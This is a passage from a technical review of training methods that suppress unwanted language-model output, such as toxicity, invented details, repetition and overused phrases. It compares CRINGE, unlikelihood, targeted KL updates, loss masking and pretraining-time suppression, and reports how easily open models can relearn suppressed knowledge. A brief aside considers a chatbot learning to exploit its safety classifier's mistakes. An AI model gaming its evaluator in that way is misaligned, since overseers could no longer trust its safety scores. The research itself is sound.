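The safety test used abusive comments from Wikipedia as prompts and counted the replies that a classifier judged safe. The contradiction test used a classifier in the same way on DECODE, a set of dialogues in which people labelled contradictions. For both tests, Adolphs and colleagues measured F1 on ordinary ConvAI2 conversations to check that the model could still converse. The third test used FITS, about 22,000 conversations in which users had marked each of the chatbot's replies as good or bad. The F1 and perplexity for this test are averages over all the evaluation data.

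| Training | Safe replies | F1 | Free of contradiction | F1 | FITS F1 | FITS perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

After one round of training, 5.5% of CRINGE's replies were unsafe, compared with 13.3% for unlikelihood, at the same F1. This is the fairest comparison because Adolphs and colleagues did not try a second round with unlikelihood. CRINGE improved in its second round, but any loss could use the new labelled replies, so that gain does not show that the contrast itself works better.

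The same classifier labelled replies in training and scored them in the safety test, so the model could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A separate check with Perspective, a toxicity detector, makes this unlikely. It rated 77.2% of the original model's replies as safe, compared with 93.8% after unlikelihood training, 97.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after two.

As an alternative to naming a better token, Adolphs and colleagues also tested a model that scores each token separately with a sigmoid. Unlike with a softmax, where tokens share probability, lowering one token does not automatically raise the others. The model's replies were safe 94.7% of the time, about as often as after one round of CRINGE, but it produced more contradictions.

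CRINGE's drawbacks were clearest on FITS conversations about topics absent from training. The second round lowered F1 there from 18.4 to 17.8 and raised perplexity from 9.6 to 11.6, while unlikelihood had an F1 of 18.5 and a perplexity of 9.0. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that overfitting was the cause. They also report that removing contradictions sometimes lowered F1 on ordinary conversation, but the test results in the table show no drop.

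F1 on ordinary conversation is also a poor measure of the quality of the safe replies. After one obscene prompt, the reply from the model trained with CRINGE was an expression of regret followed by "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

### When the competing token is also unwanted

If a bad reply contains "stupid", the model's other likely words at that position may include "dumb" and "idiotic". CRINGE can then raise the logit of another insult. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that CRINGE assumes a model good enough to produce reasonable candidates, and they did not fully examine what happens when the model falls short of that.

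The next round of training partly addresses this. If the model starts to write "dumb", the classifier marks the new reply as bad and "dumb" becomes the penalised token. The rise in safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9% is consistent with this explanation. But the correction works only if the classifier recognises the replacement as bad and the model has an acceptable alternative.

A test on a larger chatbot suggests that the fallback matters a lot. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used CRINGE to train BlenderBot 3x on conversations with the public. They compared several ways to make a three-billion-parameter version's replies safer. A reward model trained on human ratings scored general quality, and the last column covers the most hostile conversations.

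| Additional training | Reward-model score | F1 | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 17.5 | 59.8% |
| CRINGE penalty on unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.3 | 64.8% |
| One fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 13.8 | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies | 87.7% | 15.6 | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies, with a penalty in harmless conversations | 90.4% | 17.2 | 99.6% |

Penalising unsafe replies damaged the model's conversation and barely improved its safety. Supplying a safe reply as a positive example worked almost perfectly, but the model then changed the subject in harmless conversations too. In the last row, CRINGE penalises the safe reply where it isn't needed, which restored most of the lost quality. The penalty worked much better once the model had a good alternative. Adolphs and colleagues included good replies from safety datasets in their training, which may explain why their penalty succeeded.

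Positive examples also account for much of CRINGE's benefit in general conversation. Likelihood training on replies that the reward model approved raised the three-billion-parameter model's score from 83.3% to 90.3%. Adding CRINGE training on the rejected replies raised it only to 90.4%, though F1 improved from 16.6 to 17.5. A second round brought the score to 94.5%. People rated 94.4% of replies from the full 175-billion-parameter system, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor.

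### From token competitors to preferred replies

Preference pairs avoid the problem of finding a competitor by supplying a whole better reply. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted CRINGE to such pairs. Their version multiplies the combined loss on the good and bad replies by

σ((b − M)/τ)

where M is the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, b sets how wide this margin should become, and τ sets how gradually the loss switches off. Once the preferred reply is much more probable, the factor approaches zero and training on that pair nearly stops.

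A test of pairwise CRINGE on repetition used the medium GPT-2 and about 49,000 pairs. In each pair, the rejected reply contained a repeated 3-gram, and the preferred reply came from decoding that blocked such repeats. Before this training, the model averaged 15.2 repeats per reply, compared with 0.9 in human text. One round of the original CRINGE reduced this to 1.18 but lowered F1 from .117 to .113. The pairwise version reduced it to 1.39 and raised F1 to .124. DPO did about as well as the pairwise version after its second round.

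On AlpacaFarm, a test of how well models follow instructions, the original CRINGE won 47.7% of comparisons against a reference model, DPO 50.2% and pairwise CRINGE 54.7%. But DPO had only one round of training, while the two CRINGE models had two. With a second round, DPO reached 53.6%, so repeated labelling explained most of the gap between DPO and pairwise CRINGE. The best weights for the token-level contrast were only 0.005 to 0.01, so much of the push against rejected replies probably came through the factor that multiplies the loss, since widening the margin is enough to lower the loss.

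*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes KTO and BCO, two other methods for learning from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that CRINGE was built for. Both score a whole reply by how much its probability has changed relative to the original model. KTO pushes the scores of good replies above a reference point and those of bad replies below it, while BCO trains the score as a classifier of good and bad replies. Neither pairs a penalised token with a competing token. For repetition, *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) uses pairs in which ordinary training text is preferred and a copy with artificial repeats is rejected.

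Plain unlikelihood is also still used. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) adds it to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. The method collects loops from the base model's own answers, replays each with the text before it, and penalises only the repeated segment. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of repetition in models made smaller by pruning, uses token-level unlikelihood and ScaleGrad as baselines. It leaves out sequence-level unlikelihood, the more effective version, because of how much memory it needs on large models.

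## Flagged spans of false or toxic text

CRINGE and the contrastive token loss each raise the probability of one token while lowering that of an unwanted one. Zhang and colleagues instead specify a target probability for every token. They want a model to stop producing text that a person or program has flagged, such as an insult or an invented name, and otherwise behave as before. They call this a minimal targeted update.

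### Deleting a token and rescaling the rest

The update sets the unwanted token's probability to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total. In the four-token example, the other three tokens hold 0.40 between them, so each grows by a factor of 2.5:

| Token | Original | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Irrelevant | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 | 0.125 |

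One irrelevant token was twice as likely as the other before the update, and it still is afterwards.

"Minimal" has a precise meaning here. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i · log(q_i / p_i)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they match. Among all distributions q that rule out the unwanted token, the rescaled distribution has the smallest KL(q‖p), where p is the original distribution. The reverse, KL(p‖q), can't be used for this comparison because it is infinite whenever q rules out a token that p allowed.

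In the example, the divergence is log 2.5, or about 0.92. In general it is −log(1 − p), the unlikelihood loss on the unwanted token, so the loss equals the size of the smallest change that would remove the token. But minimising the loss does not guarantee that change, because the loss also falls to zero if one irrelevant token takes all the probability.

Rescaling at each position is like redrawing a token whenever the model picks an unwanted one, rather than discarding the whole reply and starting again. Suppose a model begins half its replies with opening A, which leads to an insult 90% of the time, and half with opening B, which does so 10% of the time. If every insulting reply were discarded, only 10% of the remaining replies would begin with A. Redrawing single tokens leaves A at 50%, so the model must finish many sentences without their most natural ending.

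### Training toward the target

Targeted Negative Training, from Zhang and colleagues, starts with the model's own outputs, in which a person or program flags the unwanted tokens. During training, a frozen copy of the original model supplies its full distribution at every position. The target is the rescaled distribution at flagged positions and the original distribution everywhere else. The loss is the divergence between the model's distribution and the target, with a weight α on the flagged positions.

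The push on each logit is its target probability under q minus its current probability. At the start of training, the pushes in the example are −0.60, +0.375, +0.15 and +0.075, the same as with the unlikelihood loss. The two losses differ only after the model has changed, because unlikelihood always pushes toward a rescaled version of the model's current distribution, while the new loss pushes toward a rescaled version of the original distribution.

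Suppose updates elsewhere in training have made the correct token much more dominant than it was:

| Token | Current probability | Push from unlikelihood | Push from the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Correct | 0.60 | +0.257 | +0.025 |
| Irrelevant | 0.07 | +0.030 | +0.180 |
| Irrelevant | 0.03 | +0.013 | +0.095 |

The new loss reverses the drift that unlikelihood reinforces. It also restores any poor alternatives that were likely under the original model, since it treats that model's probabilities as correct wherever nobody has flagged anything.

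Zhang and colleagues tried both directions of the divergence. Forward KL takes the target as q, and reverse KL takes the model as q. The target gives the unwanted token zero probability, which would make reverse KL infinite, so they add a millionth to every target probability. Reverse KL penalizes probability left on the unwanted token much more heavily. If that token still has a probability of 0.01 and the other tokens are in the right proportions, forward KL is about 0.010 and reverse KL about 0.082. In their tests, forward KL changed the model least but could reduce the unwanted text only up to a point. Reverse KL on the flagged tokens could reduce it further.

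Developers can also add new prohibitions in any order. Deleting the unwanted token and then the more likely irrelevant token gives the same target as deleting them in reverse order, with probabilities of 0.833 for the correct token and 0.167 for the remaining one. This works because a banned token should always have probability zero, whereas an example of good text does not show how probable that text should be. The order makes no difference to the targets, but a trained network only approximates them.

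### Invented details and toxic replies

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. They first trained it to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset and to reply to online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. For the summaries, a program picked out the names of people, places and other entities and flagged any that did not appear in the article. By this test, 21.3% of the summaries contained an invented detail. A classifier trained on spans that people had marked as toxic flagged 8.2% of the replies.

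They compared the method with two baselines, negative likelihood and unlikelihood, which both penalised the flagged tokens and applied ordinary likelihood training to the model's other tokens. They ran each method with nine values of α, from 0.0001 to 10,000. The table shows the results for models that removed at least 75% of the unwanted text. BLEU here measures word overlap with the original model's output, out of 100, and "identical" is the share of outputs that did not change. The last two columns count two obvious disfluencies, words repeated several times in a row and stray question marks in the middle of a sentence.

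| Training | Unwanted text | BLEU | Identical | Repeats | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | | | | |
| Original model | 21.3% | 100 | 100% | 76 | 0 |
| Negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1.5% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 8.2% | 127 | 324 |
| Reverse KL, likelihood elsewhere | 3.7% | 49.2 | 7.3% | 99 | 67 |
| **Replies** | | | | | |
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 16 | 4 |
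| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2.1% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20.4% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Forward KL, likelihood elsewhere | 1.8% | 33.8 | 18.2% | 36 | 1 |
| Reverse KL, likelihood elsewhere | 1.9% | 39.2 | 22.9% | 23 | 1 |
| Reverse KL throughout | 1.4% | 56.0 | 35.1% | 34 | 3 |
| Reverse KL, forward KL elsewhere | 1.0% | 60.2 | 39.6% | 21 | 3 |
| Forward KL throughout | 1.9% | 61.1 | 40.1% | 33 | 3 |

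Negative likelihood badly hurt performance on both tasks. It produced about one repeated word for every nine summaries, and one summary about an airline ended with "the" ten times in a row. Unlikelihood caused far fewer repeats but introduced the stray question marks. For example, "I'm not a troll" became "I'm not a ?? inbot". The marks are probably how T5's tokenizer prints its placeholder for unknown characters, which the original model almost never produced.

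The table also separates the effects of the two parts of the loss. Replacing unlikelihood with a KL target on the flagged tokens alone cut the stray marks in replies from 1,122 to 1 but left BLEU about the same. BLEU rose to between 56 and 61 only when the loss also held the unflagged positions to the original model's full distribution. Ordinary likelihood training on those positions makes the model more confident in the words it happened to write, which changes the model even when the penalty is tiny. The two baselines never exceeded a BLEU of 40 on replies or 54 on summaries, whatever the value of α.

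On the summaries, the new method's only advantage at this level of reduction was fluency, and its BLEU was slightly lower than unlikelihood's. The table contains just one variant for this task, presumably because the variants that stay closest to the original could not remove 75% of the invented details.

None of these updates was close to minimal. With greedy decoding, a perfect update would leave every unflagged output unchanged, or 79% of the summaries and 92% of the replies. The best model at this level left 40% of the replies unchanged, and no model left more than about 8% of the summaries unchanged.

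Training on the model's own outputs also helped. Zhang and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment using comments written and labelled by people instead, and measured each family of methods by the area under its curve of BLEU against toxicity reduction. The area fell from 73.9 to 41.9 for the new losses and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the baselines. The model's own outputs contain the contexts it reaches when generating, so training on them protects the distributions that matter most.

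Filtering the training data removed far fewer inventions than unlikelihood training. Further training on only the XSUM examples without a detected invention lowered the rate from 21.3% to 13.6%. With a BLEU of 48.0, the filtered model was also slightly further from the original than the unlikelihood model.

### Limits of the targeted update

The advantage shrank in a larger model. On a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, the new losses gave a better trade-off only for reductions of up to 50%. Larger reductions were difficult to achieve with these losses. The baselines could achieve them, but with more disfluencies. Zhang and colleagues argue that careful updates matter more as models improve, but these results offer little help to a developer who needs to remove nearly all of the unwanted text.

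The baselines also had no correct token to learn from at flagged positions. In token-level unlikelihood training, human text supplies that token. Here the model generated the flagged text and nobody had written corrections, so the baselines could only lower the probability of the flagged tokens. The comparison is fair for a developer who has labels but no corrections. It does not show how well unlikelihood would work with corrections.

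Rescaling, like CRINGE, can make another insult more likely. If the 0.10 token in the example is an unflagged insult, its probability rises to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues suggest further rounds of flagging, which are easy to add because the targets don't depend on the order in which tokens are flagged.

Automatic labels can miss errors too. The program that checked the summaries, for example, looks only for names. The article about the airline blamed poor seat sales for the cancelled flights. One of the new models removed an unsupported place name from its summary, and the program passed it even though it gave the reason as "a lack of capacity", nearly the opposite of what the article said.

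A label can also begin too early, because a token should be flagged only if no acceptable text could continue from it, and many insults share their first token with harmless words. Zhang and colleagues flag whole phrases anyway and assume that good replacements start with a different token. Their method also needs memory for the frozen copy and an extra pass through it at every training step, but running the finished model takes no extra memory or computation.

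### Reading flagged text without learning to write it

Developers can suppress unwanted text during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of human text, rather than correcting a finished model. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with small GPT-2 models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A scoring program rated each sentence or line for toxicity, personal information or badly styled code. One version of the training used likelihood on the segments that passed and unlikelihood on those that failed.

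Every objective tested substantially reduced the unwanted content, but conditional training, not unlikelihood, gave the best trade-off with general ability. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment of training text, then uses the "good" marker to request good text when the model is in use. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model still learns to write the bad text, but as text that follows the "bad" marker.

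Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, aimed to train a model to recognise high-risk text without learning to write it. Developers usually filter toxic documents out of the training data, which leaves a model less able to identify abuse. The paper's method, SLUNG, keeps these documents but changes the loss on the risky tokens. The masked version sets that loss to zero, and the other uses the unlikelihood loss. All other tokens get ordinary likelihood training. The risky tokens stay visible as context, so the model must take an insult into account to predict the harmless words after it.

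Masking the loss on a token removes only one of its two roles in training. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the target role, in which the model learns to predict the token, from the context role, in which it learns to use the token to predict what follows. The researchers corrupted about 10% of the tokens in a training text and let the errors enter one role at a time. Random words did more damage as targets, while plausible wrong words, chosen by a small language model, did more damage as context. For plausible errors, masking the loss at the corrupted positions did not reduce the damage at all, even though the researchers knew exactly where the errors were. Marking those positions in the input undid about 40% of the damage.

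Masking therefore stops a model from learning to write a span, but the model still learns from reading it. That is the purpose with toxic text, but it could be a drawback with fluent falsehoods, because the model still learns to rely on them when it predicts later text.

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had already filtered toxic text from its data. They repeated the last four billion tokens of its pretraining with about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents mixed in. A classifier labelled the sentences in these documents as harmless (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) or definitely toxic (34 million). The masked version left both toxic groups out of the loss. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic group, because penalising possibly toxic sentences had slightly harmed the model.

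The researchers measured the toxicity of the models' output by having them continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with a toxicity detector. They measured understanding by training a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text produced much more toxic output than any other method. Both versions of SLUNG avoided most of that increase, and the classifier identified toxic comments better with their activations than with those from ordinary training. Training on only the harmless Reddit text did not improve the classifier. The pattern held after instruction tuning. These results show that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model would respond well to an abusive user.

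Unlikelihood training made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, while masking did not. Perplexity on that text was 17.1 with masking, 17.4 with ordinary training on everything and 17.9 with unlikelihood. There was no difference on the model's usual training text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unlikelihood loss pushed the model away from anything resembling Reddit. Masking also made better use of larger amounts of toxic text. However, the two versions also treated possibly toxic sentences differently, so the loss was not the only difference between them.

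### Facts about people the model does not name

A second SLUNG experiment tested whether a model can learn facts about people without learning to write their names. Wang and colleagues linked this aim to copyright, since a developer may want a model to know a work but not reproduce it. They trained OLMo 1B on answers to questions about fictional authors and treated the names as risky tokens. The questions, which contained the names, appeared only in the test.

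| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary likelihood | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. After either version of SLUNG, the model usually wrote "she" or "he" instead, or left out the subject. Masking, which only stops training the model to write the names, suppressed them almost as well as the penalty did. Both versions gave roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than ordinary training.

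A model that avoids a name in ordinary answers may still retain information about it. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that a masked token's identity remains encoded in the model's internal activations. Someone trying to extract the name might still succeed, but this experiment did not test that.

Masking has also helped with a token that developers add themselves. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) places an invented marker token throughout a training corpus and sets the loss on it to zero, so the model learns to respond to the marker but not to produce it. After later training on risky advice, a 120-billion-parameter model trained this way was markedly safer and slightly more capable than an otherwise identical model trained without the mask. The researchers do not yet know why the mask matters so much.

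### When a penalty adds to masking

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit from the penalty, but also a clear drawback, although SLUNG's results might suggest that masking makes a penalty unnecessary. Regardless of how a training passage reads, the method estimates how much the probability of toxic completions would rise if the model learned each token, then subtracts the same estimate for harmless completions. The subtraction keeps common words such as "the" from being selected. The method applies negative likelihood to about 2% of the training tokens, including one neighbour on each side of every high-scoring token.

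Coalson and colleagues pretrained models of up to one billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They sampled 25 completions for each test prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic completion. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Toxic documents filtered out | 35.7% | 18.6 |
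| DPO after pretraining | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Negative likelihood on selected tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The penalty removed much more toxicity than filtering or DPO but raised perplexity by 19%. The increase was 4% in a model with 160 million parameters and reached 29% in a Llama model with one billion. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the small amount of training data and expect a smaller one in real deployments, but they lacked the resources to test this.

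The same classifier labelled the toxic examples and scored the results, which may overstate the method's effect. With a different classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity, the reduction in Pythia-1B was smaller, from 56.3% to 23.0% of prompts.

Coalson and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in a 410-million-parameter model. With a weight of zero, which is masking, 26% of prompts still had a toxic completion, compared with 57.5% after ordinary pretraining, and perplexity did not rise. A weight of 1 lowered that share to 9% and raised perplexity by 5%. At weights above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly, as expected with a loss that has no lower limit.

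The result also depended heavily on which tokens they selected. When the penalty included no neighbouring tokens, 43% of prompts had a toxic completion. Including one on each side reduced this to 9%, but including two raised it to 45%, probably because the wider selection took in too much harmless text.

Applying the same penalty after ordinary pretraining avoided most of the damage. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 8 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, so there was little reason to apply the penalty earlier if the goal was to reduce toxic output.

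### Making knowledge harder to relearn

Starting suppression early may matter more when other people can retrain the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it on the material its developers suppressed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether suppression during pretraining would make this harder. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models with between 113 million and about one billion parameters.

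They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and used the most medical quarter of what they removed as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of negative likelihood on these examples. The ordinary steps supplied the positive examples that He and Glass had found necessary. The main experiments penalised whole documents.

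The test was how much medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, a model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model pretrained on everything. In this table, the last column compares that amount with the whole of pretraining:

| Parameters | Needed after filtering alone | Needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
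| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3.1 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.010% |

Glarou and Jaggi emphasise the growing ratio, but at a billion parameters the filtered model caught up after only two or three training steps, while the suppressed model needed about 51. The ratio therefore compares suppression with a baseline that had almost no resistance. As a share of pretraining, the training needed to undo the suppression did not grow with model size, and anyone able to run the model could probably afford it.

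The ability to answer medical questions returned more slowly than the ability to predict PubMed text. When the suppressed 521-million-parameter model reached the PubMed threshold, its loss on correct medical answers was still 2.3 higher than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's loss was 1.5 higher.

Loss on non-medical web pages was only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than in the unfiltered models, a 1% to 4% rise in perplexity. Loss rose more on biology because it overlaps with medicine, but filtering alone caused much of that increase. In the largest model, loss on biology answers rose by 0.44 with filtering alone and by 0.59 with both filtering and suppression.

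The collateral change stayed this small because Glarou and Jaggi kept separate running averages of past gradients for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into updates, uses these averages to compute each update. When the two kinds of step shared averages in the smallest model, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, with no gain in resistance.

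Timing also mattered. Applying negative likelihood to the same documents after pretraining made the 521-million-parameter model only about 5% harder to retrain than filtering did. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on the unwanted subject, made it 40% harder.

### Seven suppression losses compared

Glarou and Jaggi also compared negative likelihood with six other losses in the smallest model. For this test they penalised only the tokens that a classifier had marked as medical:

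- negative likelihood that stops once a token is no more likely than a random guess from the vocabulary
- a loss that makes all tokens equally likely
- a loss that evens out only the 5,000 largest logits
- a loss that lowers the observed token to the level of a random guess and keeps the other tokens in proportion
- imitation of an early checkpoint of the same model
- imitation of a much smaller model that had seen little medical text

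Plain negative likelihood gave the best balance between resistance to retraining and general loss, but the comparison used only one retraining run per model and did not include unlikelihood. The loss that keeps the other tokens in proportion is very close to the minimal targeted update of Zhang and colleagues, except that it rescales the current model's distribution instead of the original model's.

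The two studies rank the methods differently because their goals differ. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that writes almost as before, and negative likelihood ruined its fluency. Glarou and Jaggi wanted the model to become bad at a whole subject. Continuing to push down tokens that are already rare causes problems elsewhere, but here it may be what makes the knowledge slow to return. The version that stops at the level of a random guess lacks that push and did worse.

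Suppression raised the billion-parameter model's loss on PubMed text by 8.0 relative to the unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 0.2. Glarou and Jaggi measured only how well the models predict existing text, so it is unclear how a suppressed model would answer a medical question.

Penalising only medical tokens affected biology less than penalising whole documents, but it was also easier to undo. In the smallest model, retraining took 3.1 times as long after penalising whole documents as after filtering alone, and 2.4 to 2.9 times as long after penalising only medical tokens, depending on how strictly the classifier chose them. The difference may be small because roughly 70% of the tokens in these documents were medical. Glarou and Jaggi expect token-level selection to be more useful when the negative examples come from documents that mix medicine with other subjects.

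## Banned words and phrases in creative writing

Unlike an insult or an invented name, a cliché such as "a voice barely above a whisper" can be fine in one story, and readers object only when it appears in every story. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025; final version at ICLR 2026) calls such overused patterns "slop" and compares ways of removing thousands of them at once from models with 12 to 70 billion parameters.

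### Measuring overuse

The Antislop pipeline has a model write 2,000 pieces from prompts posted on Reddit. It then computes a ratio for each word and each run of two or three words:

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

The pipeline drops function words before it counts runs of words, so the whisper phrase becomes "voice barely whisper". In the output of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs".

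The ratio does not reflect how much of the text a pattern makes up, so it tends to be high for words that people hardly ever write, such as "Elara". By contrast, Li and colleagues' penalty on overused words in dialogue applied mainly to the most common words. Some phrases with high ratios are also frequent in absolute terms. Mistral-Small-3.1 wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely whisper" 62 times in response to 96 prompts.

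Paech and colleagues listed the patterns that each of 67 models overused most. "Flickered" was among the top 120 words for 98.5% of the models, and "voice barely whisper" was among the top 40 three-word sequences for 68.7%. The lists were more alike within a model family than across families, so their pipeline builds a separate list for each model.

The choice of human text affects which words and phrases are listed. For single words, the pipeline compares the model's output, which is all fiction, with general word frequencies from the wordfreq library. "Nodded", "muttered" and "whispered" appear on most models' lists, but novelists use these words more often than news reporters do. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, recommends comparing a model's prose with human writing that has a similar purpose and audience. The baseline for runs of several words is closer to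 this because it consists of Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Paech and colleagues advise developers to have a person check any list before use, partly because a ban could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles.

### Telling the model to avoid a word

The cheapest remedy is an instruction, but naming a word can also bring it up. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, named this the pink elephant problem, after the difficulty people have in not thinking of a pink elephant. They gave chatbots conversations that tended to lead to a certain subject, such as a rival brand, and told them to discuss an alternative instead. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden subject, directly or indirectly:

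| Model | Mentions without the instruction | Mentions with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B, after training | 34% | 15% |

The instruction backfired slightly, and only in the smallest model. For the last two rows, Castricato and colleagues used DPO on pairs of replies. The rejected reply mentioned the forbidden subject, and the preferred one was a rewrite that avoided it. The test used subjects absent from training, so the models had learned to obey this kind of instruction in general. Without the instruction, they mentioned the subject as often as before. This method suits a company that wants a different ban for each customer, but it doesn't suppress phrases that the instruction doesn't name.

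In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) later measured when such instructions fail by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with a one-word answer and forbidding the obvious answer. For example, one prompt asked for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model still used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

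In most of the failures Rana recorded, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. For the most likely words, the average reduction was 0.19 in failures and 0.90 in successes. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, mostly for words that had been unlikely. Across successes and failures, the ban lowered the probability of the most likely words by an average of about 0.56. It raised the probability of the least likely words by slightly under 0.01, so naming a word that the model would probably not have used did not help on average.

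In a story, another word will nearly always work, so a ban on "shimmered" should be easier to obey than a ban on "Paris". But almost all the words on a list of 2,000 patterns are unlikely at any given point, and Rana's instruction didn't help with unlikely words.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger rebound in most of nine open models, but its evidence is weaker. Its main measure compares the forbidden word's probability soon after "do not mention X" with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Any recent mention tends to make a word more likely, even when the word isn't forbidden. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2, had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent model, showed little or no rebound.

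Punctuation can be as hard to suppress as vocabulary. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models from five companies on the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing. When told to avoid Markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bullets and bold type, the models dropped nearly all of that formatting, but most kept using em dashes. GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words, while Meta's Llama models used none. Some models used them even when explicitly told not to. Base models, which have not been trained on human preferences, already showed the tendency, and *The Last Fingerprint* attributes it to the large amount of Markdown in training text.

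Anthropic uses instructions of this kind in its own products. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), which the company places before every conversation in its apps, tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words seem disingenuous. A later passage of the same prompt uses "genuinely". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the February prompt for Opus 4.6 listed the same three words and that the April prompt for Opus 4.7 did not, presumably because the newer model no longer tended to use them. By September the ban was back, for a different model. Anthropic gives no measurement of the ban's effect.

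### Banning tokens and backtracking

A developer can enforce a ban while the model writes by subtracting a large number, such as 100, from a token's logit. But many words consist of several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also removes "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. Banning "atonic" acts too late, since the model has already written "cat" and must turn it into some other word. The bias also ignores context. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that a fixed bias adds the same amount at every step.

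Token bans remove much of the ordinary vocabulary when the list contains thousands of patterns. Paech and colleagues found the method unusable at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000, Gemma's writing score fell from about 68 to 28 out of 100, and its output contained misspellings, repetition and incoherent passages.

Their own sampler waits until the whole pattern has appeared. It then returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

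p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. A filter called min-p then discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the model draws the same token again, the sampler lets the pattern stand, which prevents an endless loop.

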